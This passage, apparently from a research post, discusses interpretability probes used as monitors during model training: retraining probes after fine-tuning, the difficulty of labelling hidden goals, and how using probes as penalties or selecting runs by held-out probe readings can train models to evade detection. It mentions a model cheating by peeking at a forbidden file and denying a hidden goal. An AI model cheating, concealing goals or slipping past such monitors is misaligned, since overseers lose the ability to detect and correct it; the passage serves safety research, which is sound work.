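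Goodfire sells access to interpretability tools, so evidence from other researchers is valuable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retraining a probe after fine-tuning restored high detection accuracy. Using several different probes during training added little benefit. Fine-tuning on preferences derived from a probe preserved detection better than methods that used a separate toxicity classifier.

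However, retraining depends on good labels. Researchers can easily label toxic text or attempts to open a forbidden file, but not denials of a hidden goal that nobody knows about, where an internal reading would be most useful. In the peeking experiment, the probes also read transcripts the model had produced before training. Their success shows that the trained model still processed those examples in a recognizable way, but it doesn't show that the probes would detect a new kind of cheating.

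The timing of the retraining also matters. A probe fitted once, after training, had no influence on the weights it tests. But when developers regularly refit a probe during training and keep using it as a penalty, the probe is part of the training process. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* singles out this practice as a greater concern.

A held-out probe is most independent when developers fit it to different examples from those used for the training probe, since two probes fit to the same data may share blind spots. Developers also have to avoid using the held-out probe to guide training. Fel and colleagues point out that developers can put indirect pressure on a model by adjusting rewards or settings in response to the misconduct they observe. If developers try twenty training runs and release the model with the best held-out reading, they have selected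 for that reading even though it was never part of a reward.
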